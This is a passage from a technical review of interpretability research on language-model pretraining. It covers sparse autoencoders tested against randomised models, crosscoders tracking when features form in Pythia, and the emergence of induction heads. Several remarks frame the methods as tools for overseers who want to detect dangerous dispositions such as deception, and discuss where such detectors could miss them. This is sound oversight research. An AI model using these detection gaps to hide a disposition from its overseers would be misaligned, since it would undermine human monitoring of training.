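- a control in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

In the noise control, a word has a different vector each time it appears, so no latent can consistently respond to it. The three randomised models perform no learned computation but still give each word a consistent vector.

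Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model, explained 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE and made the fuzzing predictions. The randomised models scored far closer to the trained model than to the noise control, which scored near chance. For Pythia-6.9B, the curves for trained and randomised models overlapped. Reconstruction scores followed broadly the same pattern. The result held in a subset of experiments with ten times as much SAE training data, and across a range of dictionary sizes and sparsity levels.

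A latent from a random model can earn a good score by detecting a single token. One latent at step 0 in the 6.9B model was active on the word "trainers", whether it referred to tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. In a model with fully randomised weights, a latent was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". This latent had only detected a token, but the automatic explanation made it sound like an abstract concept by describing it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something.

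The gap in fuzzing scores between trained and randomised models was wider in small models. Randomised versions of Pythia-70M scored relatively low, but randomised versions of larger models caught up with their trained counterparts. Heap and colleagues suggest that latents become more specific in a larger dictionary, which makes them easier to explain. If so, fuzzing scores are least able to distinguish trained from randomised models at large sizes, which overseers care about most.

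The scores also barely reflect the quality of the SAE itself. On Pythia-1B, the researchers trained a deliberately poor SAE with only twice as many latents as the activation had entries and only four active per token. It did clearly worse than the full-sized SAEs on explained variance and loss recovered, but its automated interpretability scores were similar to theirs.

### Why loss recovered has no meaning on a random model

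A standard way to calculate loss recovered is

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the model's ordinary loss, L_SAE is the loss with reconstructed activations, and L_zero is the loss with those activations set to zero. A trained model predicts text much better than a model with a layer's activations deleted, so the denominator is large. The score then measures how much of that advantage the reconstruction preserves.

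An untrained model has no such advantage. In the earlier example, the untrained network with a 50,000-token vocabulary had an expected loss of about 11.02 nats. Setting all its activations to zero makes every token equally likely, which lowers the loss to about 10.82 nats. An SAE that reconstructed the activations perfectly would therefore score 100% for restoring the slightly higher loss. For this reason, Heap and colleagues treat the score as meaningful only for the trained model. The score would have a similar problem at an early checkpoint, when the loss is still close to its starting value.

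### Token entropy

Random models produced many latents that respond to a single word, so Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads across different tokens. If pₜ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token t in its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ.

A latent that activates only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, while one whose activation is spread evenly across eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.08.

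Entropy increased from layer to layer in the trained models, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised models, it tended to be lower and did not show this increase. Entropy can therefore distinguish trained from randomised models that the fuzzing score could not tell apart.

Entropy cannot replace the fuzzing score, because the noise control had high entropy at every layer even though its latents responded to many tokens for no consistent reason and were hard to explain. In the randomised models, latents with higher entropy were also generally harder to explain. The trained model, however, contained latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate explanations. Such latents look like the best sign of learning in the study, though the researchers call the analysis preliminary and say that entropy does not measure abstractness directly.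 Trained models can also have single-token latents, so finding one does not show whether a model has been trained.

### Contrary results and limits

Other studies have found that SAEs can distinguish trained from random models. Heap and colleagues cite Bricken and colleagues (2023), who found that automated interpretability scores effectively separated trained and random transformers. Those transformers had only one layer, which fits the wider gap in small Pythia models. Heap and colleagues also cite Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from transformers trained on chess than from random ones. Useful concepts in language often correspond to rare words, whose representations stay distinct in a random network. But a chess concept such as a knight attacking two pieces at once depends on the whole board position, so no single token identifies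 it.

The chess result is encouraging for oversight because a disposition such as deception is unlikely to correspond to a single word, and a target that depends on the whole context may pass a null test that word-like features fail. However, no one has shown this for deception. Researchers can also check the SAE's output against the actual position on a chess board, a check that language models don't allow.

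The study's claim has narrowed since it first appeared under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The version Heap and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, is about what automated metrics can distinguish. They claim only that high average scores do not prove that SAEs capture anything extra from trained models, not that SAEs fail to do so. The experiments used one family of models, one text dataset and one language model to write the explanations.

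### Making the SAE random instead of the model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model fully trained and made part of the SAE random. Their results therefore concern whether an SAE's training has found the right directions and do not show what an SAE returns on an untrained language model.

Each of the three baselines restricted the training of either the sparse autoencoder's encoder or its decoder. In the first, the decoder's directions stayed fixed at random values while the encoder trained as usual. In the second, the encoder stayed random except for its activation thresholds, and the decoder trained. In the third, called "soft-frozen", the decoder could train, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

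The baselines' headline scores are close to those of fully trained SAEs. On automated interpretability, the baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. Accuracy at identifying a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from one latent was 0.69 for the baselines and 0.72 for the trained SAEs, where guessing would give 0.50. A test of causal editing changes selected latents to alter one fact, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan, and checks that other facts about Paris stay the same. The baselines scored 0.73 on this test and the trained SAEs 0.72.

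No single baseline achieved all of these scores. The table gives averages over three runs for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about two billion weights.

| SAE | Explained variance | Concept from one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
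| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder scored 0.69 at identifying concepts but did badly at editing, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.73 at editing but was well behind at identifying concepts. The frozen encoder did poorly on interpretability, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. A fully trained SAE is better overall than any single baseline, though some of the margins are small.

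Statistical tests in the paper support this reading. Across two language models, three layers and several types of baseline, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at identifying concepts in 21 of the 30 and at editing in 20. Each comparison had three runs, so a non-significant gap is weak evidence that two methods are equally good.

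The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because training can still move it a good way towards real features. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, which lets it turn by about 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it. Without training, the closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has almost no chance of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction, and infer that the SAE must work by combining nearly random directions, but their calculation doesn't rule out this partial alignment. Tightening the limit to 0.95 lowered explained variance to 0.691, while the concept and editing scores fell only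 to 0.637 and 0.681.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, so they could compare each SAE's directions with the true features. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents across a batch, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. The fourth type, TopK, which applies the limit to each example, recovered 99.9% of the features.

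TopK's success shows that the task was possible, so the other SAEs were reconstructing the data in a different way. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. An SAE with a good reconstruction score could therefore miss a rare feature. This is a problem for oversight, since signs of a dangerous disposition may rarely appear in ordinary text.

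The artificial test was harder than real use because its features were more densely packed, with about 20 active in 100 dimensions, while the SAEs on Gemma in the table above used an average of 160 latents in 2,304. It was also easier in one way, because the artificial features occurred independently. TopK also did best on a separate benchmark with correlated features, but on Gemma its partly random versions remained competitive with the fully trained one.

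### The case for SAEs

One defence of SAEs is that individual latents need not match single concepts if small groups of them do. Korznikov and colleagues tested this by giving a probe the five most relevant latents for each concept. Fully trained SAEs then beat the best baseline by 3.0% to 7.9%. They consider this margin small, and argue that researchers usually label and edit latents one at a time, which requires each latent to have its own meaning. They describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict against the method.

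Another defence is that every baseline still contains a trained part and receives activations from a trained language model. A frozen decoder with a trained encoder has plenty of real information to use, so a good score does not mean that it has found structure in noise. The experiment therefore provides only limited evidence about false findings.

SAEs also have to outperform simpler tools. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that in many settings where probes built on SAE latents had seemed helpful, the advantage disappeared against stronger baselines. If the overseer already has labels for the target, an ordinary probe with a random-model comparison is probably the better choice. An SAE is more useful when the overseer does not yet know what to look for, although plausible but empty explanations are also hardest to catch in that case.

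### Which scores pass the null test

| Score | Against an untrained network | Against a partly random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy, parts of speech | Fails | Does not apply |
| Probe accuracy, sentence structure | Passes | Does not apply |
| Probe selectivity | Passes, if the overseer compares the two networks | Does not apply |
| Explained variance | Fails in many settings | Passes |
| Automated interpretability | Fails, most clearly in large models | Nearly fails against the soft-frozen decoder; passes against the frozen encoder |
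| Loss recovered | Has no useful meaning | Fails in some cases |
| Token entropy combined with fuzzing | Passes in Pythia | No result |
| Concept from one latent | No result | Passes in 21 of 30 comparisons |
| Causal editing | Has no useful meaning, as the network knows no facts to edit | Passes in 20 of 30 comparisons |

The probe results come from ELMo and the SAE results from Pythia, Gemma and Llama, so the table can guide what to check in a new model but cannot be used to validate that model's scores. A developer who has saved the step-0 checkpoint can run the check during training with little extra work. The randomised weights should also match the scale of the trained ones, because some of the differences Heap and colleagues found at step 0 may be due to the size of the weights rather than learning. If a score is already high at step 0, it cannot be used to tell when a feature formed,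 even if the score changes at later checkpoints.

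## How interpretable features form during pretraining

To learn when a feature formed, an overseer has to recognise it at many checkpoints. Training a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each checkpoint makes this difficult because each SAE numbers its latents arbitrarily, so latent 512 at one checkpoint is unrelated to latent 512 at the next. *Learning to Read Out* points out that SAEs trained with different random seeds also learn partly different features, so a latent without a match may reflect the SAE's training rather than a change in the model. Matching latents by direction is also unreliable, because a feature's direction can change as the model learns.

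### One dictionary for all checkpoints

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by fitting one dictionary to all the checkpoints together. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024 to compare layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues applied it to pretraining in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025).

For each token x in a text, checkpoint t of the model produces an activation aₜ(x). The crosscoder combines the activations from all checkpoints into one shared list of latents,

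f(x) = σ(Σₜ W_encᵗ aₜ(x) + b_enc),

where σ sets weak values to zero. Each checkpoint then has its own decoder, which reconstructs that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

âₜ(x) = W_decᵗ f(x) + b_decᵗ.

A latent therefore keeps its number throughout training, while its direction, given by one column of W_decᵗ, can change from checkpoint to checkpoint. The crosscoder learns by minimising

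Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ Ω(fᵢ(x) ‖W_dec,iᵗ‖).

This is the SAE objective summed over checkpoints, except that the penalty Ω grows with the size of a latent's contribution, which is its activation multiplied by the length of its decoder vector.

Suppose a latent responds to the word "jump", but the model has no such feature at step 64. A long decoder vector at that checkpoint would make the reconstruction worse and add to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The vector's length, called the decoder norm, therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint.

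Ge and colleagues checked this by training a linear probe for each latent at each checkpoint to predict from that checkpoint's activations when the latent would be active. The probe's error was lower where the decoder norm was higher, with an average correlation of −0.867. The norm is therefore a good guide to how easily a linear probe can detect the feature at that checkpoint, though this does not show that the model uses the feature. The crosscoders also reconstructed each checkpoint about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone.

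A crosscoder can still split one feature into several. Ge and colleagues found three latents that responded to long passages of repeated text, each during a different stretch of training, with one abruptly replacing another. Three latents shared this role in a dictionary of 6,144 latents, and eight did in a dictionary of 98,304. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected latents that were active very often. Even so, a feature that seems to disappear may only have moved to another latent, so an overseer should look for a replacement before concluding that the model has lost it.

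### The order of events in Pythia

Ge and colleagues studied a middle layer of Pythia-160M and of Pythia-6.9B. Each Pythia model has 154 public checkpoints, from step 0 to step 143,000. The researchers used 32 of these checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000, and trained the crosscoders on 800 million tokens of text.

Some features exist at step 0 and respond to particular tokens, as many SAE latents on random models do. Their decoder norms drop suddenly around step 128, recover, and then slowly decline. Most features in the first two layers of Pythia-160M are of this kind.

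Most other features begin to form around step 1,000, about 0.7% of the way through training. Some appear abruptly and others build up over many checkpoints. The timing is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Pythia's learning rate also finishes its initial rise around this time, at step 1,430, and the study does not separate the effect of that schedule from that of what the model has learned by then.

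Most features last once they form. Ge and colleagues counted a feature as present while its decoder norm was above 0.3, and found that most of the later-forming features in Pythia-160M were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. The checkpoints are concentrated early in training, so only 21 of them (66%) fall at or after step 1,000. A feature that formed in that period and was present at more than 60% of all checkpoints therefore lasted for nearly all of the remaining ones.

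Feature directions are much less stable early in training. For most features, the direction before step 1,000 is nearly orthogonal to the direction after it. Directions then turn more slowly, and those in the final model still resemble the ones just after step 1,000. Part of the early change may come from the method, because the measurement covers features that form during training. Their decoder vectors are close to zero before step 1,000, and the direction of such a short vector means little.

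Ge and colleagues also used simple rules to pick out three types of feature in Pythia-6.9B:

| Type of feature | What activates it | Latents found | When it mostly forms | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Whatever follows a particular token | 230 | Steps 1,000–5,000 | 0.7–3.5% |
| Induction | The start of a token pair that occurred earlier in the text | 827 | Steps 10,000–100,000 | 7–70% |
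| Context-sensitive | Many tokens throughout text of a particular kind | 822 | Steps 10,000–100,000 | 7–70% |

This order makes sense for the first two types because the standard induction circuit relies on information about previous tokens. The rule for context-sensitive features is crude. It selects latents with more than 4,000 activations in their 20 strongest text samples, excluding latents that are active almost everywhere.

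More complex features tend to form later, but the link is weak. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme). The ratings correlated at 0.309 with the training step at which each feature peaked, so timing accounts for only about 10% of the variation in complexity. An overseer therefore could not use complexity to predict when a feature will appear.

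### Which features a prediction depends on

A feature can be present without affecting what the model predicts. To find the features that matter for a task, Ge and colleagues compared pairs of prompts such as "The teachers near the desk" and "The teacher near the desk", which call for "are" and "is". They gave each latent the score

[fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x̃)] · ∂m/∂fᵢ,

where x and x̃ are the two prompts and m measures the model's preference for the correct verb. The score estimates how much of the preference comes from that latent. They averaged the gradient over ten points between the two prompts, since a single gradient can be misleading when the change is large.

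Features for plural nouns appeared first in Pythia-160M. Features for the phrase between the subject and the verb ("near the desk") appeared later, and three of these were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Two of the three mark the end of such phrases, one more accurately than the other, so the change in the largest contributor may partly reflect the splitting described above. Either way, an overseer who followed only the most important latent would have lost track of the mechanism.

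Ge and colleagues then removed either the top-scoring latents or all the others. On agreement tasks and on copying repeated sequences, a few tens of latents were enough to disrupt or restore performance across checkpoints. A harder task was to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Removing the top latents damaged performance on this task, but keeping only those latents did not restore it, so the method had found some but not all of the parts the model needed.

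Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, studied the same grammatical ability with a different measure. They trained crosscoders on sets of two or three checkpoints, chosen where subject–verb agreement accuracy or the similarity of activations changed sharply. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Pythia trains on two million tokens per step, so this rise happened between about steps 64 and 2,000, a range that includes the turning point.

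For each latent, they estimated the indirect effect (IE), which is how far setting the latent to zero would shift the model towards the wrong verb. They then compared the size of this effect across checkpoints:

relative effect at checkpoint c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|.

The table gives the results for some of the latents in Pythia-1B. Each row sums to 1, apart from rounding.

| What the latent detects | About step 500 | About step 2,000 | Step 143,000 |
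|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The ending "-ists", as in "elitists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model relies first on word endings and later on grammatical classes. Accuracy hardly changed between the last two checkpoints, but the features behind it changed, so stable behaviour does not imply a stable mechanism. The measure gives only relative importance, so a latent with a score of 0.99 at the end of training may still have a small effect. People labelled the latents by reading their strongest examples, which involves some judgement. Bayazit and colleagues report that latents from early checkpoints were generally harder to interpret.

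A similar shift took place over a longer period in OLMo-1B. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, also moved from separate features for each language towards shared ones. After 6 billion of its 341 billion training tokens, it had a detector for main verbs that worked only in English. By the end of training, the agreement features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese overlapped much more, while those for Hindi and Arabic remained largely separate. An overseer who found a feature in English text would therefore have to check whether it also worked in other languages, especially at an early checkpoint.

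### Word statistics first, features later

A model's loss falls fastest at the start of training, before most features have begun to form. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model is then learning how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and that sparse features develop once learning these frequencies no longer lowers the loss. They call these two stages the statistical learning phase and the feature learning phase.

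To test this, they estimated two distributions from 10 million tokens of text. The unigram distribution gives the frequency of each token, and the bigram distribution gives the probability of each token given only the one before it. They measured how far the model's own predictions differed from each, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(token) log[P(token)/Q(token)],

which is 0 when the distributions P and Q are the same. In both models, the two divergences quickly fell to low values. Over the same period, the training loss approached the lowest value that a model could reach from these statistics alone.

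The rest of their evidence concerns how features share the space of activations. If dᵢ is the decoder vector of latent i at a given checkpoint, and d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, the latent's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)².

A latent at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, while two latents of equal length along the same line have 1/2 each. The total dimensionality of all latents first fell and then rose around the turning point, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the features from step 0 are squeezed together to make room for new ones. The total was lower in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary was too small, so the trend in the total is more informative than its value.

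The two-phase account fits this evidence, but a model whose predictions match bigram statistics could still be building richer representations that its output does not yet reflect. *Learning to Read Out* reports an example in Pythia-6.9B. By step 512, a linear probe on the final hidden state (the list of numbers just before the output layer) could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. The prompts included "The keys to the cabinet", where the last word gives no clue that the subject is plural. Probes given only the prompt's tokens did little better than chance, as did probes on random numbers. The network had therefore learned to carry grammatical information between words before most sparse features begin to form.

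This is consistent with the crosscoder results, which concern most features in a middle layer, but it means the statistical phase describes the model's output better than its internal state.

### Reading activations through the output layer

The gap between what a model encodes and what it predicts arises partly because the output layer also has to learn. The model scores a token v by multiplying its final hidden state h by that token's row w_v in the output matrix:

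score of v = h · w_v.

Between two checkpoints, the score changes by

Δh · w_v + h · Δw_v + Δh · Δw_v.

A better prediction can therefore come from a change in the hidden state, the output matrix or both, and the scores alone don't show which. The same problem affects the logit lens, which multiplies hidden states from earlier layers by the output matrix to show which tokens score highest.

*Learning to Read Out* tracked the output matrix by fitting a crosscoder to its rows instead of to activations. In three Pythia models, the matrix reorganised most between steps 512 and about 1,600 (0.4–1.1% of training). Around the same time, its rows came to reflect word meanings. The researchers trained probes on the rows of Pythia-160M to recognise 35 categories of word, such as nouns for animals. Median accuracy rose from 49.9% at step 0 to 87.4% at the end of training, and the probes could recognise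 all 35 categories by step 1,000. In OLMo-2-7B, the largest change came between steps 9,000 and 28,000 (about 1–3% of its main training phase), though this peak did not stand out clearly from chance.

The researchers also multiplied fixed hidden states from one checkpoint by the output matrix from another. In Pythia-1B, the matrix from step 1,000 reduced the next-token loss by 1.50 nats on hidden states from step 256 and by 0.15 nats on those from step 512. The earlier states evidently contained information that their own checkpoints' output matrices could not yet decode.

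Swapping in the final matrix is less reliable. On agreement prompts at step 1,000, it raised the accuracy of Pythia-1B's verb choices from 80.0% to 92.5%. But the two matrices may arrange their rows along different axes. When the researchers rotated the final matrix to match the earlier one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 56.6%, not far above chance. The apparent improvement depended on how the axes happened to line up, so a logit lens that uses the final matrix on an early checkpoint could easily mislead an overseer.

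The timing also depends on training settings. In models with 31 million weights, the researchers changed only the learning rate of the output matrix. Its features typically peaked at step 128 with a quarter of the normal rate, step 64 with the normal rate, and step 32 with four times the normal rate. The gap between what a probe could read and what the model predicted also closed later in the run with the lowest rate, although final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Halving the initial rise in the learning rate did not change when the features peaked. This is some evidence that the learning-rate schedule did not cause the early changes, but it comes from one small model, with one run per setting.

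In Pythia, reading activations through the output layer becomes reasonable after about step 1,600. By then, the output matrix that best decodes a checkpoint's hidden states usually comes from that checkpoint or a neighbouring one. Before that, a probe is the better tool, as long as the overseer compares its result with the result at step 0. If the probe succeeds while the model's output remains at chance, the overseer has found information that does not yet show in the model's predictions.

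### How much of a layer a prediction needs

Present features may matter little to the model's predictions even after the output layer has settled. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026), Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues measured how much of a layer's activity a model needs for its predictions. They studied seven language models at eight checkpoints each, working on the output of one MLP at a time. They split this output into components with standard matrix methods and gave each component a weight zᵢ between 0 (removed) and 1 (kept). They then put the result back into the model in place of the original. They chose the weights by minimising

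preservation loss + 0.001 Σᵢ zᵢ,

so that keeping a component had a small cost. The preservation loss measured one of several things: the error in reconstructing the activations, the change in what a simple learned read-out could extract from them, or the change in the model's actual predictions. The table gives medians over the seven models. Relative KL is the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, divided by the model's original loss.

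| What the mask preserves | Components kept | Relative KL | Accuracy lost (points) | Activation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activations | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 | 0.215 |
| What a simple read-out can extract | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 | 0.270 |
| The model's predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 | 0.959 |

Replacing every activation with the average gives an activation error of 1. Masks that largely preserved the model's predictions therefore removed nearly all the variation in the layer's output.

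This could mean that a few components produce most of the effect on the model's predictions. The masks kept 7.3% of components, which accounted for 49% of the total sensitivity on one measure of how strongly the loss depends on each component. However, choosing the components with the most activation energy captured slightly more of that sensitivity. The result could also mean that a single MLP contributes little, because the residual stream carries information past it. In OLMo-1B, 21.4% of the masks for preserving predictions gave no component a weight above one half. The figure was 31.2% in ModernCamemBERT, a French model.

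The gap between 6.6% and 73.0% also depends on the penalty. Changes in predictions and errors in activations are measured on different scales, but the method adds the same penalty of 0.001 per component to both losses. The shares therefore apply only to this setting of the method. For masks that preserved predictions, they also ranged from 0.6% in OLMo-1B to 46.6% in Pythia-70M.

Changes over training were more consistent within the Pythia family. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share of components needed to preserve predictions rose by 25 to 32 percentage points. Even so, the remaining KL divergence grew by a factor of 2.0 to 2.7, so early predictions were easier to preserve. In OLMo-1B, the share hardly changed, but the KL divergence roughly doubled. The divergence fell in the two EuroBERT models, which predict hidden words in the middle of a text.

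The earliest checkpoint in any of the models was step 1,000, so these results do not cover the near-uniform predictions of an untrained model. Such predictions would be almost trivially easy to preserve. In the earlier example of an untrained network, token scores have a standard deviation s of about 0.64. If a mask damaged the activations so badly that the new scores were unrelated to the old ones, the expected KL divergence would be

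s² ≈ 0.41 nats.

Dividing this KL by the network's loss of 11.02 nats gives a relative KL of 0.037. In the seven trained models, the median relative KL for masks that preserved predictions ranged from 0.005 to 0.051. A mask that destroyed all the information in the final scores of an untrained network could therefore appear about as successful as a mask on a trained one.

A small share of components at an early checkpoint may thus show only that the model's output hardly depends on its input yet. Removing the layer's output would be a useful baseline. If that changes the predictions no more than the mask does, the mask has not identified components that matter to the predictions. Bernas and colleagues do not say when components become sufficient, despite the question in their title, and they did not follow individual components between checkpoints.

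### What a feature is worth before and after the turning point

A sparse feature found in Pythia before step 1,000 is most likely a token detector that also existed at step 0. An overseer can learn about the text and the random weights from it, but its direction will probably change. Including step 0 in a crosscoder exposes such features, because their decoder norm is already high at the start. Leaving out the earliest checkpoints can hide them. In *Learning to Read Out*, the share of early-decaying features in Pythia-1B's output matrix shrank to 0.02% when the dictionary began at step 256.

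The probe for singular and plural subjects detected a distinction that the model had learned by step 512 and later used to choose verbs. An overseer who already has labels for a simple property may therefore learn something useful before the turning point, while an open-ended search for features is likely to return mostly token detectors. The probe would probably need retraining at later checkpoints as directions change.

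After the turning point, a feature is more likely to last, and its direction changes slowly enough that a detector might need only occasional refitting. None of these studies tested a safety detector with occasional refitting. Bernas and colleagues fitted a map from components at earlier checkpoints to those of the final model, but it reconstructed the final activations no better than the average activation did. A feature that lasts also may not keep its role, since the features behind subject–verb agreement changed after accuracy had levelled off. The overseer would have to check at each new checkpoint that changing the feature still changes the model's behaviour.

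Even long after step 1,000, failing to find a feature is weak evidence that it won't form later, because context-sensitive features in Pythia-6.9B mostly formed after step 10,000. A disposition such as deception would presumably depend on context too, so its absence at step 5,000 would mean little.

Ge and colleagues' crosscoders combined activations from all 32 checkpoints of a finished run, so later checkpoints helped to identify features at earlier ones. Someone overseeing a run in progress has only the checkpoints up to the current step, say step 5,000, and the crosscoder's dictionary may omit a feature that is still weak. They would have to retrain the crosscoder as training continues, which takes more compute as the number of checkpoints grows. Bayazit and colleagues estimate that training a crosscoder on three checkpoints of a model with a billion weights takes about 12 hours on one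 A100 graphics processor.

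## How circuits and measurable abilities appear

Features show what a checkpoint represents, but its abilities depend on its circuits. The best-studied circuit in language models is the induction head, which is simple enough to test at any checkpoint. Researchers have identified when induction heads form, predicted their formation, and followed individual heads through the rest of training.

### How an induction head works

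Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later comes to "Dr" again. A model with an induction head will tend to predict "Okafor", even if the name never occurred in its training data. In general, the text has the form A B … A, and the circuit predicts B. It needs two attention heads:

1. A previous-token head in an earlier layer works at the position of B. It attends to the position just before and copies A's identity from there. The list of numbers at B now records that this token came after an A.
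2. The induction head, in a later layer, works at the second A. Its query matches any position with the record "came after an A". It therefore attends to B, copies B's identity and raises B's score as the next token.

The induction head uses the output of the previous-token head, so it must be in a later layer. A one-layer transformer can perform the same task only if it is enormously wide.

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, so researchers can test it on random ones, which rule out help from memorised word pairs. The usual test shows the model a random sequence of n tokens twice. A head's prefix-matching score is its average attention from each token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first:

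score = (1/n) Σ α(xᵢ → xᵢ₋ₙ₊₁), for i from n + 1 to 2n,

where α is the attention weight. This score also needs a null comparison. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, calculated that a head in a model that sees only four tokens at a time must score above 0.72 to beat random attention at the 1% level. With 16 tokens, the threshold falls to 0.16. Some of their models had high scores for this reason alone and contained no induction heads.

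### A sudden change early in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers and found that induction heads form abruptly. It measured in-context learning as the gap between a model's loss on the 50th token of a text and its loss on the 500th, because a model that uses its context should predict later tokens better. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) reports that this gap was below 0.15 nats before the change and about 0.4 nats after it, at every model size with more than one layer. Kendiukhov dates the change to 2.5–5 billion training tokens, while Aoyama and colleagues, describing the same study, date it to 1–3 billion.

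A simplified model suggests why a two-part circuit appears suddenly. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, and suppose that the improvement in prediction is proportional to a × b. Neither head helps without the other, so the pressure on each to grow depends on the strength of the other:

da/dt = b and db/dt = a.

If both heads start at 0.01, they grow exponentially and reach 1 after 4.6 units of time. Their product is only 1% at the halfway point and 10% at three quarters. Someone who measured only the improvement would see almost no change for the first half of that time and then a rapid rise, even though both heads grew throughout.

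Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads are the main source of in-context learning. They showed this in small models by removing heads, but their evidence for larger models was mostly correlational. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), as cited by Aoyama and colleagues, dispute part of the claim and attribute a model's ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt to a different set of heads.

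### Predicting when the heads form

Three quantities could plausibly determine when induction heads form: the size of the model, the number of text sequences in each training step (the batch size B) and the length of each sequence (the context size C). Aoyama and colleagues trained models with 50 million to 350 million weights on a billion tokens each, varying all three. They took the emergence point to be the step at which the best head's prefix-matching score starts to rise. After adding six Pythia models, they fitted this rule to 35 models:

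U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where U is the number of training steps. Each step uses B × C tokens, so the number of tokens is

N = e^13.26 B^0.63 C^0.38.

Among models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, size made no significant difference. The correlation between predicted and observed token counts was 0.986. When the researchers fitted the rule to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77% to 93% of the variation in emergence points.

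Every Pythia model trains on 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or about 2.1 million tokens. With unrounded exponents, the rule predicts that induction heads start to form around step 410, after 0.86 billion tokens. A token count from one training run may not apply to another with a different batch size because, under the rule, doubling the batch size means the heads form after 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens.

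All six Pythia models use the same batch size and context size, so they test whether the rule is independent of model size better than they test its exponents. In the smaller models, the emergence point changed little once batches exceeded 128 sequences. The rule also leaves out the vocabulary and the learning rate, either of which could matter.

The training data determine whether induction heads form. In experiments with artificial text, the researchers controlled how often an earlier token came up again and how often the same token then followed it. When 10% of tokens repeated an earlier one, heads formed if the same token followed at least 30% of the time, but not at 20%. If a model was trained on text with few repeated pairs, failing to find induction heads therefore would not mean that the test came too early.

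### Early heads and final heads

An overseer who finds a circuit early in training would want to know whether the finished model will still use it. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, looked for induction heads at up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about one billion of its seven billion weights for each token. The paper is a single-author preprint and covers one training run per model.

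Xu ran each model on 2,000 sequences of random tokens containing the pattern A B … A. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to B, divided by its average attention to other positions. Xu counted heads with a selectivity of at least 50 as induction heads. The table shows when the test first found about two thirds of the final induction heads, and when it had found them all.

| Model | Final induction heads | Two thirds found after | Share of training | All found after |
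|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 3 | 6 billion tokens | 2% | 80 billion tokens |
| OLMo-1B | 3 | 10 billion tokens | 0.3% | 3,048 billion tokens |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 4 | 41 billion tokens | 0.8% | 1,677 billion tokens |

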